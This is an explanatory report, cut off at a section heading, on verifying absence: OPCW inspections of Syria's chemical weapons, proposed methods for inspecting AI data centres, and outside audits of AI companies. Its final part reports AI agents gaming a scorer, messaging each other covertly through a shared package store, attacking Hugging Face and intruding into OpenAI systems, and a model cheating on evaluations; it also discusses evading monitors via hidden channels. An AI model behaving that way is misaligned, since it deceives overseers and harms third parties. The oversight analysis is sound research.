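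Inspectors needed Syrian visas to enter the country and Syrian escorts to travel through it during the war. The assessment team worked mainly through rounds of talks in Damascus, where officials explained the gaps it had found but supplied few original records. Between talks, the team visited sites and took samples. In April 2021 Syria refused a visa to one of the team's experts. The OPCW would not let the host choose its inspectors, so the team stayed away until January 2023, when a smaller group returned for limited work. A host that can exclude individual inspectors can keep out the person most likely to recognise a false answer.

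Samples still produced some of the team's best evidence. Reuters reported in May 2015 that inspectors had found traces of sarin and VX at a military research site that Syria had not declared. In September 2020 the team sampled large storage containers and found undiluted chemical warfare agent that Syria had not accounted for.

By early 2023 the team had opened 24 issues with the declaration and resolved four, leaving 20 open. By the end of 2024 it had opened 26 and resolved seven, leaving 19. The number of open issues is a poor measure of the problem, because an issue may concern anything from a missing document to a large quantity of nerve agent. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that the 19 open issues involve large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria may not have declared or that inspectors could not verify.

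### Barzah and Jamrayah

Barzah and Jamrayah, near Damascus, belonged to the Scientific Studies and Research Centre, the agency that the US Treasury held responsible for Syria's unconventional weapons. In November 2016 the Executive Council ordered inspections of both sites twice a year, with sampling and access to every room.

The first inspection fell well short of that order. According to Greengarden's *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the OPCW told Syria on 19 January 2017 to expect inspectors at Barzah on 29 January. Two days before the team was due to deploy, Syria postponed the visit, citing security. It let the inspectors in on 25 February, 37 days after the original notice. They did not inspect all areas, and the OPCW's report did not explain why.

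Inspectors returned to Barzah in November 2017. They found no chemicals from the treaty's lists in their samples and saw nothing inconsistent with the treaty. Five months later the United States, Britain and France fired missiles at Barzah and two other sites in response to a chlorine attack that killed about 43 people in Douma. Scientists from Barzah told reporters they had been developing medicines.

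The clean samples were reasonable evidence that nobody had recently made sarin in the rooms inspectors sampled, because production tends to leave residues. They were much weaker evidence about sealed containers, which staff could have driven away, or design work on a computer. They provided no evidence about chlorine, which is not on the treaty's lists, although using it as a weapon is illegal. Even a cylinder of chlorine in plain view might have had a lawful use, since drug makers need it. Greengarden adds that the OPCW's reports do not identify which chemicals the laboratories tested for.

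Suppose a government thought it 80% likely that Barzah was involved in banned work, and that the inspection had a 20% chance of exposing such involvement if it existed. The clean result should have lowered the government's estimate only to 76%. The result was therefore weak evidence that the missiles had hit a laboratory with no role in banned work, and it did not support the claim that the laboratory had such a role.

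In November 2018 inspectors found a listed chemical at Barzah, and the Assad government never explained its presence to the OPCW's satisfaction. The chemical belonged to a family that includes nerve agent ingredients and breakdown products but also chemicals with lawful uses. The weapons that inspectors found in May 2026 were in other parts of the country, so they do not establish what was happening at Barzah in 2017.

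### The case for a challenge inspection

The governments that accused Syria never requested a challenge inspection, a short-notice procedure that no state is confirmed to have used. Greengarden argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one instead of firing missiles. He cites Paul Walker of the environmental group Green Cross, who asked why a government that had enough intelligence to choose targets had not sent inspectors to them.

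Requesting a challenge inspection would have had some advantages. Even the slowest timetable in the rules gives a host only about five days between notice and access, compared with 37 days at Barzah. Russia could not have vetoed the inspection, because stopping one takes 31 of the Executive Council's 41 votes. When the council censured Syria in July 2020, only three members voted against.

Governments could already ask the OPCW to visit a suspect site under the 2013 decision, without making a formal accusation. The inspectors lacked a cooperative host, and a challenge inspection would have depended on the same visas and escorts. Security delays were hard to interpret. The danger was real, since attackers had hit an OPCW convoy in May 2014, but Syria could also have used a delay to stall without openly refusing.

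By 2018, a joint investigation by the OPCW and the UN had already blamed Syrian forces for several chemical attacks. A government that had established that Syria used chemical weapons had little to gain from an inspection of one building, and a clean result would have given Syria something to cite in its defence. According to Trapp, the dispute over chemical attacks had polarised the OPCW's governing bodies, so members would probably have split the same way over an ambiguous result.

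A challenge inspection would have been most useful if a government had known exactly where weapons were. There were more than 100 suspect locations, so a request based on a guess would probably have sent inspectors to the wrong one.

### What inspectors have found since December 2024

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the new authorities had given OPCW teams visas, escorts and full access to sites and staff (Global Issues, *UN hails new era of cooperation over Syria’s chemical weapons stockpile*, 2025). By January 2026 the teams had visited 19 locations, four of which Assad's government had declared, according to Scoop's *Syria Signals Renewed Cooperation On Chemical Weapons Destruction*. By late May they had visited more than 20, collected 19 samples and interviewed former weapons experts several times.

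The inspectors also received many documents, including 34 sealed boxes in January and more than 7,500 pages in March. Syria's foreign minister said in October that his government had handed over more than 100,000 documents. According to SANA, the state news agency, another minister said in November that it was more than 100,000 pages, which could mean far fewer documents.

The most important find came in May 2026, when inspectors discovered dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of records, at several undeclared locations in central Syria and near the northern coast. According to the news site Arab 48, Syria counted 54 bombs like those Assad's forces used at Lataminah in 2017 and 25 rockets like those fired at Ghouta. *Syria announces 1st chemical materials destruction since fall of Assad regime* (News, 2026) reports that an American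 diplomat described the munitions due for destruction as empty. Empty munitions are still illegal if they are designed to deliver chemical weapons.

In June, Syria added a production facility, a nerve agent ingredient, empty munitions and two storage sites to its declaration. The table lists what the OPCW has confirmed and what it still has to establish.

| Subject | Confirmed | Still open |
|---|---|---|
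| Bombs and rockets | Dozens of undeclared munitions; 42 bombs destroyed in August 2026 | Whether more exist |
| Barrels buried in the ground | Two chemical warfare agents, from samples taken in August 2025 and January 2026 | The full extent of the work at the site |
| Undeclared locations | At least four of those visited may require declaration | What happened at these and at most of over 100 others |
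| 75 undeclared cylinders near Aleppo | They disappeared from a location that Syria had reported to the OPCW | Who took them and where they are |
| Equipment identified in early November 2026 | Nothing final | Whether it served to make or use chemical weapons, which the OPCW thinks likely |

A suspect location may not be a weapons site. Inspectors had visited about 20 locations by May, and at least four might require declaration, roughly a quarter of the visited locations that Syria had not already declared. If the OPCW had chosen its visits at random, this would suggest that about 25 of every 100 suspect locations might require declaration. The true number is probably lower because the OPCW gave priority to the most suspicious places, but it could be higher because the OPCW is still analysing what it collected.

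The missing cylinders show that evidence can disappear even when the host cooperates. The new government has to secure military sites after a 14-year war, and inspectors have to avoid landmines. OPCW staff left Syria on 17 March because of the regional security situation and did not resume visits until the spring. Syria's UN ambassador said in September that Israeli attacks had at times stopped the destruction work completely.

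A cooperative host may also have an interest in the result. Syria's new government gains from exposing weapons that Assad's government had an interest in hiding, because exposing them discredits Assad and helped restore Syria's rights in the OPCW in July 2026. The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026) reports that Russia, Assad's former ally, told the Security Council it had "reasonable doubts" about findings against the old government. The new government's interest gives the OPCW good reason to check for itself where each item came from. But it gives little reason to doubt the overall findings, because the OPCW had concluded that the old government's declaration was incomplete long before the new government took power.

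### Which doubts proved right

Fernando Arias, then head of the OPCW, said the May find confirmed the organisation's repeated assessment since 2014 that the Assad government had "withheld information", according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. The new finds confirm that assessment in general, but each of the older issues needs its own evidence.

Gaps in Syria's paperwork had raised suspicion that it was hiding munitions. Reuters reported in 2017 that inspectors could not account for about 2,000 bomb casings, which Syria said it had converted into conventional weapons and then used or destroyed. The empty bombs found in 2026 make that explanation harder to believe, although they may not be among those casings.

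Suspicions about undeclared chemical agents came largely from sampling. The two agents in the buried barrels are consistent with those suspicions, but they don't explain the traces that inspectors had found in other places years before. Syria kept the munitions away from declared sites, so ordinary visits to those sites were unlikely to reveal them.

Some of the best evidence came from places outside the government's control. In April 2017, nearly three years after Syria had supposedly given up all its sarin ingredients, sarin killed more than 80 people in the rebel-held town of Khan Sheikhoun. Investigators who blamed Assad's air force could use evidence from victims and from the attack site, which was much harder for the government to clean up than a laboratory. Because people were still dying from chemical weapons, the gaps in Syria's records deserved more weight than those in Iraq's had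 in 2003.

So far, inspectors have confirmed dozens of munitions and some agent in barrels, but not the large quantities of agent that the open issues might involve. Assad's forces may have used that agent, destroyed it or never made it, or some may still be hidden. The documents could help settle this if they include production records, though the foreign minister says the old government hid or destroyed some of its files.

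The new government wants a timetable for finishing inspections and ending the special measures against Syria, according to Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting*. In October the OPCW's new head, Sabrina Dallafior, said the most urgent priority was still to assess the sites of greatest proliferation concern, as Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons* reports. On 24 November she announced that suspected weapons equipment had been found earlier that month, according to SANA.

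## AI data centres: what an on-site inspection could verify

Chemical inspectors in Syria could test a suspicious barrel for nerve agent, but an inspector in a data centre would find rows of identical computers, and those training a banned AI model would look the same as those forecasting the weather. No treaty yet provides for inspections of AI data centres, so there are no findings of "no violation" to check against later evidence. The evidence consists of proposals, calculations and a few small technical tests.

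Most of the proposals would limit training, the process of adjusting the billions of numbers that make up an AI model until it performs well. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips working together, often for months. Researchers measure this work, called compute, by the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, focuses on chips because they are physical objects and so easier to control than data or algorithms.

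### What a visitor can and can't see

From outside, an inspector can see the size of the buildings, the electricity supply and the cooling equipment. These limit how many chips can be running. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, draws up to about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts before cooling. Inside, the inspector can count the chips, read serial numbers and follow the cables. The cabling can help indicate whether the chips are set up for training, because chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that run a finished model to answer users' questions (inference).

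Inspectors touring a data centre cannot see what the chips are calculating, what data they are using or why. Power readings help a little, because large training runs draw a lot of power steadily. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that climate simulations and financial models can look similar, and that nobody has published a false-alarm rate for detecting training this way. Software that also analyses network traffic and chip activity has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but the operators in that work were cooperative, like the hosts of Britain's practice inspections. Nobody has systematically tested such software against an operator trying to disguise training.

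What inspectors need to see depends on which absence claim they want to support:

- **No undeclared chips.** This claim is about completeness, so inspectors have to look beyond the declared sites.
- **No training run above a limit.** Inspectors have to know how much the declared chips calculated and how much of that went into any one model.
- **No banned kind of training.** Inspectors, or a device they trust, have to examine the code and data, because a small training run can use a forbidden method.

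### How much a small gap allows

Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, which is about the speed of an H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they achieve 40% of that speed. Together they would perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second, so 10^26 operations would take about 29 days.

Over a year the site performs about 1.3 × 10^27 operations. If inspectors can account for 95% of them, about 6 × 10^25 remain unexplained. If the limit is 10^26 operations per run, the host would need about 19 months to complete one banned run with the unexplained capacity. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a limit of 10^24. The unexplained 5% would then be enough for about 60 banned runs a year, and the whole site could complete one in seven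 hours. To rule out even one banned run in a year, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.9% of the site's capacity.

The 40% is also an estimate. If the chips achieved 42%, the host would gain another 6 × 10^25 operations a year without any gap appearing in its records. Inspectors therefore need to know how efficiently a given job can run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the problems researchers still have to solve.

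This method is called compute accounting. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), the host keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors check the register, and the host then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. The proposed measures supply different parts of that argument.

| Measure | What it can establish | What the host reveals | Readiness |
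|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Declared chips are where the host says they are | Number, type and location of chips | Usable now |
| Cameras and seals | Nobody has moved or rewired those chips | Layout and staff movements | Usable now |
| Limits on network links | Groups of chips can't efficiently join one large training run | Cabling and data rates | Probably needs only minor changes to existing equipment |
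| Network recording | Data shown to inspectors later is what crossed the network | Coded fingerprints of all traffic, and samples of the data in an isolated room | Many parts exist, but no tested system |
| Checkpoints and re-running | Declared training happened as described | Model, code and data, to the machines that repeat the work | Small-scale tests |
| Jointly trusted facility | Answers to agreed questions about secret models | Secrets to the facility, answers to the inspectors | Not built |

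### Counting and guarding the chips

Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, countries would have 120 days to register every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. The register would list each group's location, the type and number of its chips and, where possible, their serial numbers, and would be updated every 90 days. A country would give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and inspectors could watch the move. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had overseen their destruction, so a host couldn't explain a missing chip by saying staff had thrown it away.

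Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. The IAEA runs more than 1,400 cameras and has over 23,000 seals at nuclear sites. Ansari argues that equipment for monitoring AI chips should meet the same standard as those seals, which must reveal tampering but need not make it impossible.

Cameras and seals can show that the declared chips have stayed in place. To find out whether other chips exist, inspectors would have to trace chips from the factories that make them. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced AI processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes a type of machine needed to produce them. Inspectors could compare factory output with the countries' registers, much as UNSCOM used foreign suppliers' records to expose Iraq's imports of growth media. This would work best for chips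 made after an agreement began. For older chips, investigators would have to piece together sales records and look for smuggling. China's own growing supply chain is a further difficulty.

### Monitoring the network

A host could let inspectors limit the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a connection to the outside only fast enough to carry text. The group could be used to answer users' questions but couldn't efficiently share a training run with other groups, and inspectors wouldn't need to see any code. Whether this is enough again depends on how many operations the limit allows. At the speed assumed above, 128 chips would take about 62 years to perform 10^26 operations, but only about seven and a half months to perform 10^24. Better methods for training over slow connections would also weaken the restriction.

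A more ambitious design records everything that enters or leaves a group of computers. Cankaya proposes it in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper for rival governments that don't trust each other's equipment. A simple device on the network cable calculates a hash of the traffic, a short code that acts as a fingerprint. The inspectors receive only the hashes, which don't reveal the data, and the host keeps the data. Later the inspectors choose hashes at random, and the host has to produce the matching data inside an isolated room at the site. A host that has altered or deleted the data fails the check.

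If a share p of the records is false, and each check of a false record exposes it, the chance that n random checks find at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 300 checks find no false records, inspectors can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the records are false. With 3,000 such checks, that limit falls to about 0.1%. The number of checks needed doesn't grow with the size of the data centre, so monitoring a large site takes relatively little work.

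These figures cover only work that left a record. Chips training a model exchange most of their data with one another, so a device on the outside connection may record little of it. Inspectors would have to draw the boundary around the whole training cluster or record its much faster internal links, which is harder and more expensive. A host might also try to send data past the recorders by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya wants to make such hidden channels very slow, because blocking them completely is probably unrealistic.

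The recorders also need protection. Guards or cameras would have to watch everyone who entered the data centre and what equipment they touched, and both sides would inspect the simple optical parts that copy and direct the signals. Cankaya believes the whole system could in principle use off-the-shelf components, but nobody has tested it against a determined attacker.

The same working paper describes one direct test of absence. Inspectors fill a computer's memory with random data, then request randomly chosen pieces of it on a very short deadline. A computer secretly holding something else won't have room for all the random data and will answer late or wrongly. Filling the main memory of a few hundred chips would take tens of minutes, and filling their storage drives would take hours. The test could show that a machine held nothing else at that moment, but not what it had been doing an hour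 earlier. Early experiments are under way.

### Re-running declared training

During training, developers regularly save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. Inspectors could use these copies to check a declared training run without repeating all of it:

1. The host saves checkpoints and records the code and data it used between them.
2. It gives the inspectors hashes of all this, so that it can't change the records later.
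3. The inspectors choose some intervals between checkpoints at random.
4. A computer that they trust starts from the checkpoint at the beginning of each interval, repeats the training and compares its result with the next checkpoint.

If a run has 1,000 intervals and the host has falsified 50, repeating 60 intervals chosen at random gives about a 96% chance of including at least one falsified interval. This uses 6% of the original compute.

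The comparison is difficult because computers round off numbers as they calculate, so doing the same sums in a different order gives slightly different results. An honest host could fail unless it had recorded the type of chip, the software versions, how it divided the work among the chips and how many examples they processed at once. Cankaya has reproduced the exact arithmetic of a small language model with software that imitates the original chips, but the process was slow. A host could also design code and data to pass a partial re-run while misrepresenting the rest of the work. Baker and colleagues list detecting this as an unsolved problem.

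If a re-run matches the declared work, inspectors can subtract that work from the site's computing capacity. They still can't tell how the site used the remaining capacity, so re-running supports a claim of compliance with training limits only when combined with compute accounting.

Re-running is more useful for checking the claim that no banned kind of training took place, because the inspectors' computer has the code and data. Checking whether the code uses only approved methods may be fairly straightforward. Deciding whether a model is meant for a forbidden purpose takes judgement, as does deciding the purpose of work in a biological laboratory. Cankaya suggests leaving this judgement to AI inspectors that report only a short verdict, but it isn't known how easily a host could fool them.

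### A facility that both sides trust

Few hosts would hand a rival their best model, so the re-running has to take place somewhere that keeps the model secret, much as an information barrier keeps warhead designs secret. Harack and colleagues propose running private checks in a data centre that both sides have verified. Cankaya proposes a smaller facility inside each monitored site, with at least three separate computer systems, one trusted by the host, one by the inspectors and one by a third party. All the systems would receive the same data, and no result could leave the facility unless their outputs matched.

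The duplication is necessary because nobody can prove that a complex chip contains no sabotage. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer could alter a chip's chemistry in a way that even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal. With three systems, an attacker would have to compromise all of them in the same way. A single compromised system could still leak a little information by producing a result that differs from the others, since the mismatch itself is a signal. The two sides would therefore have to agree in advance how many mismatches to tolerate.

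Inspectors would also need a procedure for deciding what a mismatch means, since it could come from cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in a chip's memory. A host that knows it can blame the equipment is less deterred by the risk of detection, but treating every fault as a violation would soon wreck the agreement. The working paper leaves this procedure to future negotiators.

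### Are these checks feasible?

Harack and colleagues judge that rules on computing in data centres cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. They reach this view despite some pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.

Baker and colleagues are also hopeful. They describe six largely independent layers of verification, and think a full version of any one could verify compliance by itself. Three use technology: security features in the chips, recorders on the network, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They expect that a host could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, but that governments could start on the other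 three with little preparation. Their analysis covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

Ansari is more cautious about the hardware. He rates 20 mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. Chips that reliably count their own operations, for example, might take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Scher and Thiergart argue, in effect, that governments needn't wait, because inspectors with enough physical access can often substitute for missing technology. This is plausible for counting chips, but much less so for working out what they are calculating.

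All these judgements rest on designs and expert opinion. No trial has had one team hide a large training run in a working data centre while another tried to find it, so nobody has measured the probability of detection. Verification that relies on people has a longer but mixed record. Defectors exposed much of the Soviet biological programme, but Iraqi scientists withheld information from inspectors.

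### Switching off what inspectors can't check

The draft agreement of November 2025 doesn't depend on all this technology becoming available. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as Cankaya does, and believe that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, could lead to human extinction. Their agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. If inspectors couldn't verify what a group of chips was doing, the host would have to turn the chips off, and the inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off.

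Shutting down chips would give the strongest evidence of absence of any of the proposals, because a chip without power can't train anything and inspectors can confirm with a meter that the power is off. It would also give the host a reason to help inspectors find a method that works, since under this draft the host would otherwise lose the use of its chips. Under the chemical weapons treaty, by contrast, a host that limits access may leave inspectors with an inconclusive result and carry on. The drawback of a shutdown is that many chips doing lawful work might have to stop.

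The rule would apply only to chips that inspectors knew about. For suspected secret sites, the draft includes challenge inspections with access within 24 hours. Until then, officials could search people as well as vehicles leaving the site. This is much faster and stricter than the chemical procedure. But an inspection would need the consent of every member of the executive council, which at first would consist of the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, which no single country can lawfully do under the chemical weapons treaty. The inspected country would also have to approve the inspectors. Because of these weaknesses, each government would rely heavily on its own intelligence agencies, as the drafters expect.

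The draft also allows managed access. Sensitive sites, such as military data centres, could have more automatic monitoring and admit foreign inspectors to fewer areas. A government planning a secret training run would therefore have a reason to put it at one of these sites.

### Inspections without an accuser

Governments have been reluctant to make the accusation that a chemical challenge inspection requires. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari and published by Uppsala University, proposes that an AI treaty avoid this problem by triggering inspections automatically. A new international inspectorate would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, and any unusual pattern would lead to an inspection.

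In data on 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, inspectors from international organisations used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors whom governments sent to check one another. The data describe what governments agreed to, not how often each arrangement caught a violation.

An advantage of automatic triggers is that no government would have to take the political risk of making an accusation. But they need a low false-alarm rate, and nobody has published a rate even for power monitoring. A system that assessed 500 honest data centres every week and wrongly flagged 1% of them each time would produce about 260 false alarms a year, while the draft superintelligence agreement allows only 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. Governments would soon press for a higher alarm threshold, and a careful violator would try to stay below it. A sensible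 compromise would be to request records after an alarm and visit only if the records didn't explain it.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues also expect staffing to be difficult. International inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An AI inspectorate would have to keep revising its methods, because the technology changes substantially every six to 24 months.

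### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Like enriched uranium, AI chips are hard to make, come from few suppliers and can be counted. An inspectorate could register chips, seal them and track them from the factory, as the IAEA does with nuclear material.

The comparison with nuclear inspections no longer holds once the chips are running. Inspectors found uranium particles at Varamin about 16 years after Iran demolished most of the buildings. A finished calculation leaves no such residue in the chip, because the heat disperses and new data overwrites the old. Someone could also copy the trained model file to another site and delete the original. Evidence may survive in electricity bills, purchase records and staff memories, though the bills can't show what the electricity was used for.

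Network recorders would partly solve this by creating a lasting trace, since inspectors would already hold the hashes when the host decided to hide something. Inspectors who arrive late at a nuclear plant can still weigh the uranium, but they can learn very little about training that took place in a data centre before recorders were installed.

Small, scattered clusters are an even harder problem. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 H100s would be hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. Their draft agreement leaves groups of up to 16 unmonitored. By their estimate, which assumes faster, less precise arithmetic and 50% use, one such group would need two years to reach 10^24 operations. But 100 such groups could do it in about a week if linking them caused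 no delays. Linking them would violate the agreement, but inspectors would have to find them first, and 16 H100s draw only about as much power as a home electric-car charger.

The problem also grows with time. If research continues at its recent pace, the compute needed to train a model of a given ability will fall by a factor of three each year. After three years, training that once took 10^24 operations would take about 4 × 10^22, and inspectors would have to look for clusters about one twenty-seventh the size. The drafters would therefore also ban research into more efficient training and enforce the ban through interviews, whistleblowers, tracking where researchers work, and auditors inside the organisations most likely to break it. They admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers could escape notice.

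## Outside reviews of AI companies and the legal powers of auditors

Nobody has yet inspected an AI data centre under a treaty, but outside reviewers have been testing AI companies' models since at least 2023. The companies decide what these reviewers may see and often what they may publish, so the reviews are a form of managed access with the company as host. Much of the recent evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit research group that takes no payment for its assessments but accepts free use of the companies' models.

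### From testing a model to examining a company

At first, reviewers mostly tested models that were finished or nearly so. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company arranges such tests. Outside groups get early checkpoints, sometimes with the safeguards removed, and some can read the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. They run their own tests, such as checking whether the model can help with hacking. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published require the groups to get the company's written approval before they publish research from this work.

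Such tests can show what a model can do, but they are much weaker evidence about the company, which chooses the model to be tested. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways a correct test can lead to a wrong conclusion. A company may have dozens of versions of its models, and the riskiest may be an internal tool with wider permissions than the public product. It may change a model's filters or give it new tools after the test. It may also protect its public service well but its stored model files badly, and a thief could run those files without any safeguards.

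METR's review of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 was a test of this kind, with some extra information from the company. METR could use the model with and without safeguards, read its chain of thought and see OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. It tried to measure the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model could complete half the time. But the model cheated so often that the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 if it counted as success. METR trusted neither figure. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores from OpenAI and the general trend in AI progress.

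METR found the open cheating somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed misbehaviour and reported it, which suggested that it would notice something worse. The UN inspectors' discovery of an illegal Iraqi missile in 2003 made their other results more credible for a similar reason. But METR warned that if a later model misbehaved less, outsiders might not know whether it had improved or had learned to avoid detection. To find out, they would need deep access to the company's internal systems, which reviewers don't get in a traditional pre-release test.

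OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's review before publication. METR understood that they would check only for confidential information, and says it did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the review as formal oversight.

A veto over publication can mislead readers even if every published review is accurate. Suppose three of ten reviews find a serious problem and the companies block two of those three. Readers will see seven favourable reviews and one unfavourable, so they will think serious problems are less than half as common as they are.

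### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine whole companies and state how much confidence their access justifies. They define four AI Assurance Levels. The dates in the table are their estimates from January 2026, and those for the two highest levels assume heavy investment.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could detect | What they could still miss | Ready |
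|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several versions of one system, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safety documents | Undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | Already in use |
| 2: moderate | Months; some access to the workings of key systems, samples of training logs, computing records and staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of test results | Problems in areas they didn't sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
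| 3: high | Years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Sabotaged monitoring equipment; collusion among several parties | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections and records that reveal tampering | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

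At level 1, an auditor might conclude that a three-week test found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At level 3, the auditor might conclude that the company had no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. The second conclusion is a real claim of absence, and to make it the auditor would need a continuous view of the company's training and the same compute accounting that treaty inspectors would need in a data centre.

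The two lower levels can reveal mistakes but are unlikely to reveal fraud. At level 2, auditors check much of the evidence themselves, but they still assume that the areas they sample are typical and that nobody is deceiving them. These assumptions are reasonable when a company wants help finding its own errors, but not when auditors need to check whether it is hiding a model, since that would involve deceiving them.

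Level 4 is meant to work even if a rich and determined company tries to deceive the auditors. The auditors would need chips that can prove what they have been running and logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. They would also take some chips apart to look for tampering, and specialists would test the monitoring system by attacking it. Brundage and colleagues call this infeasible today because the technology isn't ready and no organisation could carry it out. One system for testing a model while protecting both sides' secrets has worked with the AI company Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small models outside commercial use.

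Money is a smaller obstacle. The paper loosely estimates that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. Independence may be harder to arrange. The paper calls for someone other than the audited company to pay from level 3 upwards. Some of its authors work for METR and other groups that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in more audits, but their account of what existing audits miss doesn't reflect well on those groups.

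They also want auditors to draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. This would discourage refusals, but someone has to decide what counts as a good reason. A company can nearly always claim that its training methods are valuable secrets, and the claim will often be true.

### Four companies in early 2026

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) took the wider view that Brundage and colleagues recommend. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment, which covered 16 February to 16 March. Each company let METR use its most capable internal models and read their chains of thought, and supplied information about how its staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with that company what could be made public, and then wrote a joint report.

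METR assessed whether AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, could start a "rogue deployment" inside a company. It defines this as a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It judged that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust against the company's security and monitoring.

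The second half of that judgement is an absence claim, but it concerns an ability rather than an activity and covers only one month. METR expected the agents' ability to sustain such a deployment to increase substantially within months. The judgement also doesn't establish that no rogue deployment existed at the time. To establish that, METR would have had to search the companies' computers, but it mainly tested models and relied on information from the companies.

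The companies could not veto the joint report, an improvement on earlier arrangements, but they could redact any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also admits it left out some unflattering claims to protect its working relationships, but only claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

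Any company could also have left silently before approving disclosure of its information. The four named companies stayed, but a reader can't tell whether a fifth joined and left after an unfavorable private report. METR says the exercise was not designed to provide robust accountability.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, when hundreds of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI then invited three researchers from AI safety nonprofits to study the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

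The agents were supposed to work in isolation. Many had exercises that were impossible to solve as instructed, so they looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. They found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. Roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined the attack, apparently to find out how the scorer worked.

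OpenAI offered the team two days on its premises, from 29 to 31 July, then invited it back on 5–6 August and 15–16 August, for six days in all. The agreed scope was seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July, though nearly all the records the team read dated from 7 July or later. The team was not to judge OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or plans to prevent another attack. The scope also excluded earlier message boards that agents had used during training since May, and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

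The team could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to ask for records. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Each transcript was a full record of one agent's actions and reasoning. The team complained in a draft that its data were incomplete. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents whose records mentioned the message board, including some the team already had. The team thus gained access by telling OpenAI in writing what it could not conclude. Chemical inspectors can do the same, but they have only 84 hours to do it.

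To check how complete the new set was, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity. The check is good evidence that OpenAI had not left out a large group of agents, but it could easily have missed a small one. If 1% of the messages had come from agents outside the set, a random sample of 100 would have included none of those messages about 37% of the time.

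### What the team would not rule out

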